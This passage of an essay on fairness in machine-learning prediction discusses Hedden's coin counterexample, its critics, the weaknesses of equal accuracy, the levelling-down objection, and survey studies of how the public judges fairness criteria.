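| Predicted tails | 8 people, 1 gets heads | 10 people, 4 get heads |
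| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

Hedden checks eleven criteria, and the predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups. One of those ten requires the ratio of predicted positives to actual positives to be equal across groups. Thorndike proposed it in 1971, but Hedden credits it to a 2017 paper by Thomas Miconi. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, since the predictor plainly does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

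Hedden's conclusion is only about whether the criteria are necessary for fairness. He accepts that violating one can be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration alone doesn't guarantee fairness. He also acknowledges that rooms, unlike races and genders, have no history of oppression and don't affect which coin a person gets. But even one unrealistic counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary.

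The evidence from unequal rates can still be strong. If Hedden sent 2,000 people at random to each room instead of 20, both rooms would almost certainly have similar mixes of coins and similar error rates. A large gap between large groups therefore needs an explanation. It may come from past discrimination, poor data or a biased predictor, and only the last is unfairness in the predictor itself.

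Hedden argues that without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different risks depending on a person's group. He would keep calibration even if that requires using group membership. Suppose there are unlabeled coins in two rooms, and each coin has a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. Only a predictor that uses the room as an input can be calibrated, and Hedden is inclined to allow this.

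### Replies to Hedden

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a person's credit score describes how other, similar people behaved. The four argue that this difference matters morally, so a criterion unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. This is a real gap in the analogy, but Hedden has a second version of the case, in which real borrowers with ordinary risk scores are randomly assigned to the two rooms. Those scores also come from other people's behaviour, yet the borrowers seem to suffer no unfairness because of their room.

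Other critics question the special status of calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring nobody thinks a lack of calibration is enough to make a decision unfairly biased, and sees no clear reason to treat algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that violating calibration is unfair in some uses and not in others. Someone also has to choose which groups matter, because calibration in every possible group requires perfect prediction. For example, the people who will repay a loan are a group, and a score calibrated within that group would have to be 1 for everyone in it.

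Deborah Hellman (2020) objects in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration, which requires a score to mean the same for each group, concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns how the judge acts. Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. If a court's tool errs towards detention for one group and towards release for another, it may give the two groups' interests different weight. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and half the false negative rate for white defendants.

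Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. This caution is necessary because the ratio depends on who applied as well as on how the lender weighs the two kinds of mistake. In the example with 100 applicants per group, the threshold shows that the lender weighs both kinds identically for everyone, but the ratio is 3 in group A and one-third in group B.

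Elzayn and Goldin give a more direct reason to care about error rates. They argue that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike, so a group whose good applicants get systematically lower scores has a complaint even if the scores are calibrated. They add that this complaint, like the one about miscalibration, grows with the size of the gap. If they are right, a designer can weigh small violations of different criteria against each other and need not treat one criterion as essential and the rest as worthless. But a lender learns which applicants were good only after the decision. When the decision is made, applicants are alike if the lender has the same evidence about them, and defenders of a single threshold would say that it already treats such applicants alike.

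In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) offer a condition called "Spanning" as a replacement for calibration that avoids its conflict with equalised odds. Every calibrated score meets Spanning, but a score can satisfy both Spanning and equalised odds even in non-trivial cases. Spanning improves on the weaker condition about average scores, which still conflicts with equal error rates. Compatibility with equalised odds is not by itself a moral reason to adopt Spanning.

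Some of the disagreement is about where to apply a criterion. Hedden's argument is mainly about predictions, and he leaves room for different thresholds when decisions are made. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poorer drivers most. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate score and address inequality through its decisions or other policies. Hedden concedes that this may be politically impossible, and that the people who design a score often control nothing else.

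### Equal accuracy on its own terms

Equal accuracy appeals to people because they expect a tool to work as well for them as for anyone else, but it gives every mistake the same weight. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that an equally accurate medical test could leave one group undertreated and the other overtreated. A missed case of rabies is so dangerous that doctors treat the patient even after a negative result.

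A developer can also equalise accuracy by making a predictor worse for one group. Hedden's predictor makes four mistakes in room A and eight in room B. Nobody can improve on its predictions for room B, so equalising accuracy requires four more mistakes in room A. The predictor could make them by calling tails for eight of the twelve people whose coins land heads three times out of four, but this would not benefit anyone in room B.

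Equal accuracy is therefore more useful for finding a problem than for solving one. A developer can use a gap in accuracy to detect poor data on one group, but training a classifier to eliminate the gap can either raise accuracy for the group with lower accuracy or reduce it for the other.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. The levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit made famous, is that a person who values only equality must prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people do better. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers in fair machine learning have adopted this view by accident. By measuring only the gap between groups, they treat a loss for one group as if it were as good as a gain for the other.

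Their main example is a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer first flags more of the Black patients about whom the tool is unsure. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, so the developer stops when any more would be unacceptable. If a gap remains, the developer can close it only by flagging fewer white patients, which makes the tool miss more of their cancers.

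Ordinary methods raise the worse-off group's rate and lower the better-off group's, because they equalize the rates with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have uncertain predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for the Fairlearn package on the Adult dataset with three different constraints. Each time, the constrained rate rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off one. They add that developers usually report only the gap between groups, so their reports don't show which group lost out.

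They propose a minimum rate for every group instead of an equal rate. The earlier lender with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 shows how the two approaches differ:

| | No adjustment | Equality of opportunity | Minimum of 65% | Minimum of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good applicants approved, A and B | 90%, 56% | 56%, 56% | 90%, 65% | 90%, 90% |
| Bad applicants approved, both groups | 125 | 88 | 440 | 1,340 |
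| Total mistakes | 400 | 700 | 680 | 1,480 |

The cheapest way to achieve equality of opportunity is pure levelling down, since it helps nobody in group B. A minimum rate of 65% leads to slightly fewer mistakes and gets loans to 35 more good applicants in group B. But the lender also has to approve 315 more people in group B who will default and face fees and a damaged credit record. Minimum rates work better in cancer screening, where an unnecessary scan does much less harm than a missed tumour.

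Mittelstadt and colleagues tested minimum rates on the Adult dataset and raised women's selection rate to match men's without lowering men's. They reported results only on the training data, and acknowledged that levelling up typically reduces overall accuracy more than an ordinary constraint does for the same degree of equality.

Another option is to minimise the error rate of whichever group has the highest. This resembles John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable if they benefit the worst-off. In Hedden's case, it would leave room B's error rate at 40%, since nothing can lower it. Taken literally, though, the rule ranks four mistakes in room A no better than eight, so it needs a second step that reduces the other group's errors as far as possible. The rule would also allow many extra mistakes in a better-served group to prevent one in the worst-served group. If it uses overall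 error, it also treats all mistakes as equally bad, as equal accuracy does.

### What defenders of equality reply

Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value other things besides equality. They can say that levelling down improves a situation in one respect but makes it worse overall. On this view, the levelling-down objection defeats a rule that demands equality regardless of what is lost, but a lender may still accept some loss of accuracy to narrow a gap between groups.

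Equality can also have good effects that error rates don't measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be right when it removes an unjustified advantage in a competition for something scarce. For example, American colleges may be unable to fund women's sport at the level of their most privileged men's teams, so fairness may require cutting the men's budgets. Loans and university places can be scarce in this way, but correct cancer diagnoses aren't, because finding one patient's tumour doesn't stop a doctor from finding another's.

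Levelling down can also put pressure on people with power. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could likewise refuse to release a model that works well only for the majority, which would give the company a reason to improve it for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it describes current practice, since most developers level down without noticing. This justification also holds only if the measure is temporary and improvement is possible.

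The symbolic effect can also be the opposite. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Neither Black nor white residents then had public pools, so access was equal, but the city had made clear that it would rather close the pools than integrate them.

### What the public prefers

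In surveys, people do not favour any single criterion everywhere. For *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw pairs of algorithms, with each algorithm's predictions and the true outcomes for a few people, and chose the more discriminatory algorithm in each pair. The researchers chose each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, so that a few questions could identify the criterion closest to that person's choices.

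Demographic parity best matched participants' judgments of fairness, both for predicting crime and for predicting skin cancer. This held even when the researchers explained the other criteria and made them easier to compare. The result supports neither side of the academic debate, because error rates and calibration both depend on true outcomes, which demographic parity ignores. It may partly reflect that seeing who received a positive prediction is easier than working out an error rate. When Srivastava and colleagues asked people to trade accuracy against equality directly, participants gave accuracy more weight if a mistake could do serious harm.

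Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) tested the choice between equal accuracy and equal error rates more directly in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*. They asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to compare two models for bail decisions. Each model equalised one property across racial groups and let another vary. The properties were accuracy, false positive rates, outcomes and whether the model considered race. They also varied which race did worse.

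Participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, which matches Zafar and colleagues' advice for bail. But no preference was overwhelming, and a substantial minority strongly favoured the opposite choice in every trade-off. Wording also mattered, since participants didn't treat "fair" and "unbiased" as synonyms. Even when most participants considered a model both fair and unbiased, they didn't agree that it was better than a human judge.

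In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena and colleagues (2019) asked people to divide money between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. Participants tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those rates over splitting it equally or giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate. A lender that can only approve or reject each applicant can't divide money this way, so the result doesn't apply directly to a classifier.

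Some survey respondents may not understand the criteria they are judging. Saha and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* and found that people who understood a criterion better tended to like it less. Approval in a survey can therefore reflect confusion, so researchers need to test comprehension before they tally responses.

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 studies and found that nearly all the evidence came from Western democracies. The studies also measured fairness in many different ways, which makes their results hard to combine.

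A well-designed survey can show whether people would accept a decision system, which mistakes they fear most and whether an explanation changes their minds. This matters to a court or city choosing a criterion, because people have to live with the result. But a survey can't show that the majority is right, since most respondents could prefer a rule that harms a minority. Defendants and welfare applicants, who are harmed by the mistakes, may also be underrepresented in online surveys.
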